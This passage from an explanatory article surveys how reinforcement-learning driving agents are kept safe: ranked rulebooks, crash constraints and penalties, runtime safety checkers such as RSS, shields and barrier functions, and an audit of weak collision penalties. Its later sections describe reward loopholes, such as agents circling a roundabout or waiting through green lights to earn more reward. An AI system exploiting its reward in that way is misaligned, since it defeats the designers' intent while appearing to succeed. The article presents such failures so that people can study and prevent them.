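The best-known version for driving comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car supplier Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that scores an outcome 0 if it complies fully, and higher the worse the violation. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less. When the rules form a single ranked list, this works like alphabetical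 order, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match.

In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car comes upon an obstacle too late to stop. It can hit the obstacle or swerve across a double line. The rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves. If there is an oncoming car in the other lane, both options end in a crash. Under a rulebook that treats crashes the car causes as worse than crashes others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the notion of an infeasible situation, so that the car always has a least bad option.

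Fixed weights can't fully reproduce such an order because any finite weighted sum allows trade-offs between priority levels, as Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexicographic Descent*. Their method starts from a weighted sum and shrinks the weights of the less important rules towards zero as the optimisation proceeds.

*LexiSafe* (2026) offers some evidence from reinforcement learning. It describes training an agent on recorded data from the MetaDrive driving simulator, with avoiding crashes ranked above avoiding speeding, and both ranked above reward. The agent consistently met the top-ranked safety limit before pursuing anything else, even when speeding was ranked above crashes. When training instead combined these objectives in a weighted sum with a small weight on crashes, the policy often exceeded the crash limit to earn more reward.

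Strict ordering works badly for probabilities, though. If crash risk outranks progress, cutting the risk from 0.0010001 to 0.001 justifies any delay, and the safest option is usually not to drive at all. Designers therefore have to relax the ordering. They can treat all risks below a threshold as equal, which brings back the limit d, or rank some forms of progress higher, as Censi and colleagues do in an example where the rule against getting stuck behind an obstacle outranks the rules on clearance and lane keeping.

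People may also disagree with the ranking. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes an algorithm that swaps the priorities of groups of rules whenever the swap better matches human judgements about driving. The reordered rulebooks matched human judgements significantly more often than the original did, so a ranking needs justification as much as a weight does.

### Constraints and penalties in driving tests

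*CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Duckietown, a platform for small robot cars on miniature roads. The constrained agent earned reward for distance, with a limit of 0.02 on its average collision cost per drive and another limit on how far it strayed from the lane centre. The other agent had a fixed reward. In simulation with continuous control, the collision cost was 0.05 for the constrained agent and 0.34 for the fixed-reward agent. With discrete actions, the costs were 0.17 and 0.38, respectively.

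The constrained agents also drove further on average, so their safety didn't come from driving very slowly. But they exceeded the collision limit by factors of 2.5 and 8.5. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, and the distances with continuous control varied widely.

Li, Yu and colleagues ran a larger comparison at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The penalty agent received −50 for a collision and +50 for arriving. The Lagrangian agent trained under a limit of 0.2 on a separate cost for crashing, leaving the road and getting too close to either hazard. The table also includes the agent that maximises the worst quarter of its returns, without the runtime filter that Li and colleagues add in their full system. A violation is a collision or another serious rule breach, and a frozen car is one that runs out of time.

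| Traffic | Agent | Arrived | Violation | Froze | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Penalty | 75.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% | 94.4% |
| Normal | Lagrangian | 74.5% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 95.3% |
| Normal | Worst quarter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 95.3% |
| Dense, left turns | Penalty | 61.3% | 35.3% | 3.3% | 81.6% |
| Dense, left turns | Lagrangian | 67.8% | 23.1% | 9.4% | 93.6% |
| Dense, left turns | Worst quarter | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% | 93.2% |

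In normal traffic, the constraint mostly replaced violations with freezing, and about as many cars arrived as before. In dense traffic, it reduced violations and increased arrivals. The agent in the "worst quarter" rows fits the constraint view least well. It had no separate limit on harm, but it still had fewer violations, less freezing and more arrivals than the Lagrangian agent. Part of its advantage probably comes from its five critics, since an agent with several critics but without the focus on bad outcomes had a 15.2% violation rate in normal traffic.

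These gaps may also be partly due to chance. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that two groups of MetaDrive agents, trained separately with identical settings, differed by 11.5 percentage points in their rate of catastrophes. The penalty and Lagrangian agents differed by about as much at the junctions.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same measure of risk as a constraint and, separately, as a penalty in the reward. The measure combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, for everyone involved. They trained agents on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo, tested them on 75 others, and reported risk scores instead of crash rates. Without any risk term, the average risk to other road users was 0.398. The penalty reduced it to 0.158, and the full constrained agent reduced it to between 0.071 and 0.099, depending on the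 limit.

That agent had a memory of recent events and a training scheme that replayed rare, high-risk moments more often. When Li and Okhrin removed either feature, the constrained agent no longer reliably outperformed the one trained with a penalty, and it failed to keep its cost within the limit during training. Dangerous moments are rare, so the cost is close to zero most of the time and the algorithm has little to learn from. Li and Okhrin don't report trying a range of penalty weights, so a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

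A well-chosen penalty can be enough without a constraint. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) lists three simulated drivers with different penalty weights for collisions and leaving the road. At weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0, they collided in 4.4%, 0.5% and 0.0% of runs, and their success rate rose from 95.6% to 99.8%. The heaviest penalty caused no visible freezing. However, the runs lasted only nine seconds, and someone had to find the right weight.

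### Whether a limit avoids putting a price on harm

A limit on the average still permits crashes, and it doesn't control where they happen. If a fifth of all trips pass through a crowded district and 5% of those end in a crash, a policy that never crashes elsewhere meets the 1% limit exactly. Designers can set separate limits for places or groups of road users that they identify in advance. They can also give each situation its own multiplier. Li, Yu and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind in normal traffic. Its cars froze in 22.1% of drives and had no fewer violations than the ordinary Lagrangian agent.

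Under a constraint, the policy also gains nothing from being safer than the limit. If hurrying saves time, the best policy crashes as often as the limit allows, whereas with a penalty, every crash avoided still increases the total reward. It makes sense to use both, as Li and Okhrin do. They limit risk and also subtract 10 from the reward for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

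Setting the limit to zero doesn't make the principle that a car should never accept more crashes in exchange for speed workable, because no moving car can guarantee that it will never crash, and even a parked car can be hit. In the update rule, d = 0 means that λ can never fall, and it rises after every batch that contains a crash. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies groups of simulated agents rather than cars, sets its collision limit to zero but caps the multiplier λ. Once λ reaches the cap, the constraint becomes a fixed penalty. A similar problem affects filters that check actions while the car is driving. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that demanding zero risk at every step may leave no permissible action, so it allows some risk but penalizes it.

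The final λ also acts as a penalty for crashing. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares Lagrange multipliers to penalty coefficients. The term λ × d in the formula for L is the same for every policy, so with λ fixed, training maximises the return minus λ for every crash. A designer who had guessed the final λ at the start could have used it as the collision penalty C.

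With the constraint, the crash penalty λ adjusts during training. If the simulated traffic becomes denser, λ rises until the crash rate returns to the limit d, whereas a fixed penalty lets the crash rate drift upwards. This partly addresses the complaint about the long queue. But λ stops adjusting when training ends, so if the roads are busier than the simulator, the finished policy can exceed the limit, just as a policy trained with a fixed penalty can.

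Supporters of constraints can accept all this and still argue that a crash limit is easier to justify than a weight. People can compare a limit of one crash per so many drives with the record of human drivers, and a regulator can test whether a car meets it without seeing the reward function. A collision penalty of 39.5 cannot be interpreted without the rest of the reward, because doubling every other term halves its effect. Even the lesser limit in Duckietown has a physical meaning, since 0.5 stands for an average of five centimetres from the lane centre. Gao and colleagues stated a collision limit of 0.02, so readers can see that their agents failed to meet it.

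The argument holds only if the cost measures something that outsiders can count too. At the simulated junctions, a crash had a cost of 5 and the limit was 0.2. The cost was discounted by 1% per step, at ten steps a second, so a crash ten seconds into a drive counted for only 37% of its full cost. A policy that crashed only at that point, and was never in danger otherwise, could have crashed in 11% of drives without exceeding the limit. Without discounting, the limit would have allowed crashes in at most 4% of drives.

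Very low limits are also hard to train for and verify. Li, Yu and colleagues note that safety signals can become sparse or weak near the boundary of what the constraint allows, which makes learning slower and less stable. Showing with 95% confidence that a car crashes in fewer than 1% of drives takes about 300 drives without a crash. For a limit of one in a million, it takes about three million.

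## The view that a separate safety layer must have the last word

Three million crash-free drives would support a limit of one crash per million drives, but only for the software that drove them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, make a similar calculation for deaths in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their target is at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. A fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it meets this target, and start again after any change to the planning code.

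Rare events also make training difficult. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, had already argued that maximising an expected reward can't guarantee safety. Suppose an ordinary overtaking attempt returns between −1 and 1, and a crash, with probability p, returns −r. Crashes lower the average return by about p × r, so r must be much larger than 1/p to outweigh the gains from overtaking. If p is one in a million, r must be well over a million, and the variance of the return, roughly p × r², also exceeds a million. Almost every batch of training drives contains no crash and gives the algorithm no information about crashes. When a batch does contain one, the penalty far outweighs all the other returns in that batch.

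A constraint on the crash rate depends on the same rare events, and it too controls only an average. Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues at Ford add in *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that a neural network only approximates the values it learns, so even a fully trained agent has a small probability of choosing an unsafe action. People who hold this view conclude that a separate component must check each action while the car is driving.

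### Propose, check, replace

The arrangement has three steps, which repeat many times during a drive.

1. The policy proposes an action or a planned path.

2. The checker tests the proposal against its safety rules, using the positions and speeds of nearby road users.

3. If the proposal passes, the car carries it out unchanged. If it fails, a fallback replaces it, usually by braking or with the closest action that passes.

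*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one version, the simplex architecture. An advanced controller drives until a safety condition fails, and then a simpler one takes over and carries out a prescribed response. The advanced controller regains control once the condition holds again with some margin.

When a separate safety layer has the last word, any proof of safety only has to cover the checker and the fallback. Engineers can make the policy as large as they like and retrain it without redoing the proof. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) placed a rule-based layer behind a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving, and the combination took full control of a real car in downtown San Francisco. Their planner learned by imitation, but a checker that looks only at the proposed path can check one from a reinforcement learning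 planner in the same way.

The Ford system applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Its policy drives on a simulated motorway by choosing among 12 combinations of speed and lane changes. The filter checks whether the gap to each relevant vehicle is large enough for the difference in speed. If the gap ahead is too small, the filter replaces the policy's action with holding speed, braking or braking hard, depending on the time to collision. It also blocks or aborts a lane change when a vehicle in the target lane is too close.

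### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The Mobileye researchers aim for a car that never causes a crash, rather than for absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can't ensure that none of them will hit it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. Their method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas for five rules: a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given, and it must be careful where visibility is limited and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

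For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ (rho) is the response time of the rear car. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case. The front car brakes at its maximum rate B, while the rear car accelerates at a during its response time and then brakes at only b, the least it can be relied on to manage.

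For example, two cars might be travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

- During the response time, the rear car travels 7.5 + 0.4 = 7.9 m and reaches 16.5 m/s.
- It then needs 16.5² / 8 = 34.0 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 15² / 16 = 14.1 m.
- The safe distance is 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 28 m.

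That is a little under two seconds of driving. If the gap shrinks below 28 m, the rear car can still accelerate at up to 3 m/s² for half a second, because the formula already allows for it. After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A proof by induction shows that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. A crash can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and a car that responds correctly from that moment either restores a safe gap or stops before contact.

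RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. A car travelling alongside in the next lane therefore doesn't trigger braking. If two cars are heading towards each other in one lane, the gap must be long enough for both to stop. At 15 m/s each, with the same response time and acceleration and both cars braking at 4 m/s², the safe distance is about 84 m.

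*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) calls the method a control envelope. A policy can take any action while the distances are safe, but must follow the prescribed response when they aren't. Abouelazm and colleagues put similar distances into a reward, where enough progress could outweigh the penalty for getting too close, a trade-off that a safety layer doesn't allow.

### Shielding

Engineers have to derive each RSS formula by hand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the checker automatically from written rules. Designers state the rules, such as never jumping a red light, in temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time. They also supply a coarse model of what the environment can do.

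An algorithm then treats the task as a game in which the environment can make any move the model permits and the agent tries never to break a rule. The algorithm finds the set of all states from which the agent can always follow the rules, whatever the environment does. The resulting shield blocks only actions that could take the agent out of that set.

The shield therefore sometimes has to act well before anything looks wrong. In one example, a tank holds 100 litres, and its inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres per second can flow in while nothing flows out, so the level can rise by 6 litres before the valve can close. The shield therefore keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. For the same reason, it would have to slow a car heading for a cliff long before the edge.

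A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe, which also works for a policy that has finished training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shielding method on a simulated car that learned to drive clockwise around a block. The map was 480 pixels square, with walls but no traffic, and computing each shield took two seconds. The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and they argue that any method of this kind needs one. Supplying that model is the hard part on a city street, which is far more complex than the test map.

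### Control barrier functions

Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so a checker can often adjust a command slightly instead of replacing it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe safety with a function h of the car's state, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary. They then require every command to satisfy

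rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. Far from the boundary, h can fall quickly. Near it, h has to fall more slowly, and at the boundary it can't fall at all. A car that starts in the safe region and always satisfies the condition stays there.

For example, suppose a car must keep a gap of at least two seconds, so h = gap − 2v. It is driving at 15 m/s behind a car at a steady 12 m/s, and α(h) = 0.5h. The gap closes at 3 m/s, and an acceleration of a makes the required gap grow by 2a per second. The condition becomes −3 − 2a ≥ −0.5h, which gives the highest permitted acceleration:

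| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 10 | 1.0 m/s² |
| 34 m | 4 | −0.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0 | −1.5 m/s² |

*On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) describes using such functions as safety filters, which modify the commands of a potentially unsafe controller. The filter finds a safe command, usually the one closest to the original, by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. If the policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² at a gap of 40 m, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s². If the policy holds the car's speed, the filter changes nothing. At 34 m, the filter starts to slow the car gently, which passengers would notice less than a sudden stop.

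Ames and colleagues also include performance goals in the optimisation, but only as soft constraints. In adaptive cruise control, the car slows below its set speed whenever necessary to keep a safe gap.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo calls its onboard validation layer non-negotiable for expanding driverless service safely. The layer checks every path the Waymo Driver proposes against hard physical limits and traffic law, and it acts as a "hard backstop" if a path violates a limit or risks a collision.

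Waymo's case is partly about its competitors. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, couldn't meet Waymo's safety requirements at its scale. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour a company with its head start.

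Waymo describes the layer as independent. It is a separate AI-based system, not a set of fixed formulas like RSS, and its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. How much protection it adds depends on whether its mistakes differ from the Driver's. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 trips and a checker misses one dangerous path in a hundred. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in a million trips. But if both learned from similar data and the checker misses half of the policy's dangerous paths, one gets through every 20,000 trips.

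The objection that motivated the safety layer also applies to a learned checker. If maximising an average reward can't guarantee what the policy will do, it can't guarantee what the checker will do either. One reply is that judging a path is easier than finding one, and that fixed physical limits leave the learned parts less room for error. Another is that even a hand-written checker needs some learned component to recognise a pedestrian. Both replies are reasonable, but they support treating a learned checker as a useful second opinion rather than a proof of safety. Waymo doesn't say which parts of its safety layer are learned, whether the layer has its own sensors or perception, or how often it rejects a path, so outsiders can't judge how independent it is.

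### What a check adds in simulation

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on the drawbacks of checking. Its system, CLRE, is not a reinforcement learning policy. It improves the paths produced by existing learned planners while the car is driving, without changing the planners themselves.

CLRE starts with the planner's path for the next three seconds. It optimises this path from several starting points, with rewards for progress and penalties for getting close to where other road users are likely to be. Each candidate must then pass a feasibility test, which requires the rectangle around the car to stay at least 5 cm from the predicted rectangle around every other road user. The car follows the best candidate that passes. A separate execution layer uses a forward radar to cap the car's speed and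 trigger emergency braking, and also smooths ordinary braking.

CLRE, used with a planner called VAD, reduced collisions from 117 to 97 on 220 CARLA routes and raised the average share of the route completed from 55.7% to 71.5%. Hu and colleagues then tested the system on the first 36 routes with parts removed one at a time.

| Version | Collisions | Collisions per km | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
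| Full CLRE | 10 | 3.18 | 75.2% |
| Without the feasibility test | 17 | 5.40 | 74.4% |
| Without the progress term | 2 | 0.79 | 57.6% |
| Without the execution layer | 16 | 4.98 | 75.6% |

Removing the feasibility test led to seven more collisions and changed the distance driven by less than 0.2%, so in these scenes the test improved safety with almost no loss of progress. When the progress term was removed, collisions fell to two, but the average speed dropped by a third and the car completed 15 routes instead of 22. Hu and colleagues urge caution about the lower collision count because a stalled car may never reach the hazard. The collision rate per kilometre doesn't fully correct for this, since a car can drive the easy part of a route and then stall before the difficult junction.

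Adding CLRE to another planner, DriveTransformer, reduced collisions from 20 to 5 on 11 routes, but it also reduced route completion from 85.4% to 71.1%. All these collision counts are small. The full system still collided about three times per kilometre on routes designed to be hard.

CLRE is also currently too slow for a real car. VAD takes 132 ms per step and CLRE adds 100 ms, while control at 20 steps a second would allow only 50 ms. The simulator pauses until the calculation finishes, but a real car at 15 m/s would travel about 3.5 m in that time.

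### When the checker is wrong about the road

If the policy and the checker share a perception system that misses a pedestrian, the checker will approve a path that hits her. CLRE's feasibility test has this weakness because it relies on the planner's predictions of how others will move, and Hu and colleagues accept that the test is not a formal safety certificate. Their radar doesn't depend on those predictions. Collisions rose from 10 to 16 without the execution layer, although losing the smoother braking may explain some of that increase.

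Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye address the perception problem with redundancy. At least two independent subsystems must be able to detect every object, and engineers can test each one on recorded data. They say that about 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough to validate the sensing, instead of a billion hours of driving. This reduction depends on the subsystems rarely missing the same object.

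A checker's assumptions about other drivers can also be wrong, even when its perception is correct. The 28 m gap is safe only if the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². At 10 m/s², the required gap is 31 m. If there is no limit on the front car's braking, the formula treats that car as stationary and requires 42 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, and the later standard IEEE 2846 deals with which assumptions to make.

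Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show how hard it is to choose these values. Better tyres can let the car in front brake harder than expected. Hot or wet brakes, a downhill slope or a tight bend can weaken the rear car's braking. If the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² on a slippery patch while the front car still brakes at 8 m/s², the safe gap in the example grows from 28 m to 62 m.

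Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula doesn't cover. When the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car would stop sooner. But the rear car keeps closing in until the two speeds match, about 1.4 seconds after the front car starts braking, so it needs a gap of at least 2.4 m. The original proof assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues add a term for the other case, but the omission shows that a correct proof can leave out an ordinary situation on the road.

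For varying conditions, they propose dividing the operational design domain into small segments, such as dry, flat roads and icy hills, each with its own braking limits and proof. This allows shorter gaps on a good road. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right segment, since a car that fails to notice ice will apply the wrong proof.

Shields depend on assumptions in the same way. The algorithm of Alshiekh and colleagues counts any behaviour outside its model of the environment as a win for the agent. If a cyclist does something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer applies.

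### Needless braking and missing fallbacks

Cautious assumptions make a checker brake when there is no danger. If a car leaves a gap of 28 m in dense traffic, other drivers will move into it, and each time the car has to slow down to restore the gap. Nageshrao and colleagues warn that hand-written rules can be too conservative and may fit only the situations their designers considered. The usual response is to have the checker intervene as little as possible, as shields do, or as gently as possible, as barrier functions do. Both methods still depend on how pessimistic the underlying model is.

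Braking can also harm the people behind, as in the emergencies that Wang and colleagues simulated. RSS doesn't require a car to protect a vehicle approaching too fast from the rear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately left out this duty because a car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front. RSS requires only a minimum rate of braking, which leaves the car some room to protect the vehicle behind. Still, RSS is designed mainly to keep the car from being to blame for a crash, which is a weaker goal than avoiding damage.

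CLRE's checker tests candidates only against the most likely movement of each road user, and no candidate passed in 11.2% of the moments that Hu and colleagues examined. When they required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, this rose to 22.6%. If no candidate passes, CLRE defaults to following the centre line of the route at the car's current speed, subject to the radar's limits, but nothing guarantees that this is safe.

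A filter can also have no permitted command when the car isn't in serious danger. In the barrier function example, suppose the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary van 30 m away. The filter requires braking at 7.5 m/s² to preserve the two-second gap. If the road is wet and allows only 5 m/s², no command satisfies the filter, even though the car could stop in 22.5 m. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) addresses this problem with functions that adapt to changing control limits, which also makes the method less conservative.

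When a crash is unavoidable, adapting the function doesn't help. The checker then needs a rulebook or a measure of harm to rank the bad outcomes, and its designers face the same moral choices as the designers of a reward.

### Policies that rely on the checker

A policy trained with a safety checker may never learn to drive safely without it. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an agent that can choose only acceptable actions during training. Its reward function includes a high penalty for collisions, but the agent never receives it, so if the checker later fails, the policy will not have been trained on the danger.

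With a post-posed shield, what the agent learns depends partly on how designers score a rejected action. If the agent receives the reward for the safe action that replaced it, training does not discourage it from proposing the unsafe one again. If it receives a penalty instead, it learns to avoid the unsafe action, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that some unsafe actions may remain in the final policy. They conclude that in both cases the shield must stay on after training.

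Adding the checker, or shield, only after training avoids this dependence but can reduce performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that, in tests that included cruise control, agents trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one afterwards. A policy trained without a shield may have learned a strategy that the shield keeps interrupting.

Nageshrao and colleagues offer the most practical reply, a filter that stays on during and after training. Whenever it rejects an action, the algorithm stores that action with the full collision penalty. The policy can then learn that the action is bad without a crash, and engineers can use rejections on the road to retrain it. But the algorithm never observes what the rejected action would have led to. If the filter rejects a harmless lane change, the policy learns to treat it as a crash, so an overcautious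 filter can make the policy overcautious too.

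## Whether driving rewards weigh collisions heavily enough

Even a policy that trains behind a safety layer can learn from a collision penalty, and its designers choose the size of that penalty. Driving researchers have often set it very low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited 19 papers on driving agents trained by reinforcement learning, including every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues.

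The audit covered 19 papers dating from 2017 to 2020, so it shows how researchers designed rewards in those years. It examined 10 of the papers closely, mostly through correspondence with the people who had published them. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

### Parked or crashed

The audit's simplest test compares a car that stays parked with one that drives without error until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, so a sound reward function should give it the higher return. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return.

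On the 10 km trip, the parked car gets a return of 0 and the car that crashes gets 0.5 − C, so any collision penalty C below 0.5 fails the test. The calculation leaves out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. It also treats every task as real driving, which is unfair to the one paper of the nine whose agent played a racing game.

### The crash rate at which driving and parking tie

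A reward can pass this test and still make very dangerous driving worthwhile. The indifference point is the crash rate at which a reward function scores driving and staying parked equally. If q is the probability that a trip succeeds, the two options tie when

q × (return of a successful trip) + (1 − q) × (return of a crash) = return of staying parked

For the 10 km trip, with every crash at the halfway point, this becomes

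q × 1 + (1 − q) × (0.5 − C) = 0

q / (1 − q) = C − 0.5

The ratio q / (1 − q) is the number of successful trips for every crash. A successful trip covers 10 km and a crashed one covers 5 km, so the distance driven per crash is

10 × (C − 0.5) + 5 = 10 × C km

| Collision penalty C | Driving and parking tie at one crash every |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 km |
| 39.5 | 395 km |
| 100 | 1,000 km |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 km |

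If C is 100, driving scores better than parking for any policy that crashes less than once per 1,000 km, even though the car in the left-turn example looks cautious because it waits for a large gap. C has to be 100,000 for driving and parking to score equally at one crash per million km.

Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked under each of the nine rewards, and compared it with police-reported crashes in the United States. Their lowest benchmark was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they estimated by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest reward, from Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019), has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed at impact. Even under that reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk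 teenager and still score as well as a parked car.

These figures don't predict how often the trained cars would crash. An agent that maximises its return avoids any crash it can avoid with little loss of reward, even if the penalty is small, because a crash also ends the trip and forfeits the remaining reward. With C = 0, a one in a thousand risk of a crash at the halfway point lowers the car's expected return by 0.0005, as much as a quarter of a second of delay does in the left-turn example. So the car would brake for an obstacle if that delayed it by less than a quarter of a second, but would take the risk to save a full second. When the indifference point is low, an agent can maximise its return by driving recklessly, and how recklessly it drives depends on how much time it can save.

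Human crash rates are a strict benchmark for the point at which a reward function should rate driving and staying parked equally. People who crash once in several hundred thousand kilometres presumably think driving is well worth the risk, so they would rate the two equally only at a higher crash rate. Knox and colleagues call their human figures very rough bounds for this kind of comparison. A factor of 2,000 is too large to be explained by that uncertainty, so the rewards still penalise collisions too little, but the uncertainty does affect what the right penalty would be.

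### What a penalty of 100,000 would mean

With a delay penalty of 0.002 per second, a collision penalty of C = 100,000 makes one crash as bad as 50 million seconds of waiting, or about 19 months. The car would therefore wait up to 50 seconds at a junction to avoid a one in a million risk of a crash. That seems reasonable if the crash would kill a cyclist but absurd if it would only scratch a bumper, so no single penalty can be right for all crashes.

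Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money instead. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger would pay $10 for the 10 km trip, the trip's reward of 1 stands for $10, and a death should subtract 1.16 million. If one crash in a hundred kills someone, deaths alone would justify an average penalty of 11,600 per crash, and driving would score the same as staying parked at one crash per 116,000 km. Injuries and repairs would raise the penalty.

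This approach has the advantage that each number has a meaning outside the reward function. Designers would still need to put a value on lost time, discomfort and broken traffic laws, and Knox and colleagues offer the idea only as a starting point. They also show that progress is hard to value. If reward is proportional to distance, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start, though most passengers would much prefer the second taxi.

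### Shaping, loopholes and trial and error

Besides low collision penalties, the audit found that the designers in at least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, adding reward for behaviour they think helpful in order to speed up learning. For example, they rewarded agents for staying near the lane centre, overtaking or steering straight, and penalised lane changes. These habits are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

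Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. In a method Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, the designer gives every state a score, and the shaping reward is only the change in that score. If moving 10 cm towards the lane centre adds 0.01, moving 10 cm away subtracts the same amount. Without discounting, a car that swerves around a cyclist and returns to the centre has no net gain or loss from shaping. If the car instead received a bonus for every second near the centre, it would miss out on reward while it gave the cyclist room.

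Eight of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping. None separated the extra reward from the true objective or discussed a guarantee of this kind. Only two acknowledged the shaping. One of those, on the racing game, noted that it made the car always try to stay in the centre of the track, which kept it from driving the best line.

Shaping can also let an agent collect reward through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the task. If the car on the 10 km trip received a reward of 0.1 for every kilometre driven in any direction, it could collect reward indefinitely by circling a roundabout. Rewarding the reduction in remaining route distance prevents this, because driving away from the destination then subtracts the reward that driving towards it added.

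To look for subtler loopholes, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive with some undesirable behaviour, removing only that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original drive scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. Some Roach agents waited through green lights to earn more reward at the next red, so the test would compare their return with that of a car that sets off on green. Someone has to notice the behaviour before it can be tested this way. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no other framework for validating driving rewards, and they consider manual checking for loopholes impractical in complex traffic. As a first step towards automatic checks, they propose using software that generates critical scenarios.

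The audit found no catastrophic loopholes in the 19 papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the reward weights and repeated this until the agent drove acceptably.

Weights tuned by trial and error suit the algorithm, training time and roads that the designers happened to use, and changing any of these can make the agent behave differently. The collapse of Roach's reward when Jaeger and colleagues increased the batch size looks like an example. This kind of tuning can also hide the trade-off between progress and collisions. If an agent stays still, halving the collision penalty may get it moving, but the penalty then reflects how badly the agent drove during tuning rather than how bad a crash is.

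Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. Designers can use it to tune a shaping reward kept separate from the true reward, and to correct the true reward when an agent's behaviour reveals that they had misunderstood what they wanted.

### Why a heavy penalty is hard to learn from

Designers have practical reasons to keep the collision penalty low. For example, Jaeger and colleagues gave CaRL a small penalty because an untrained agent might otherwise learn never to set off.

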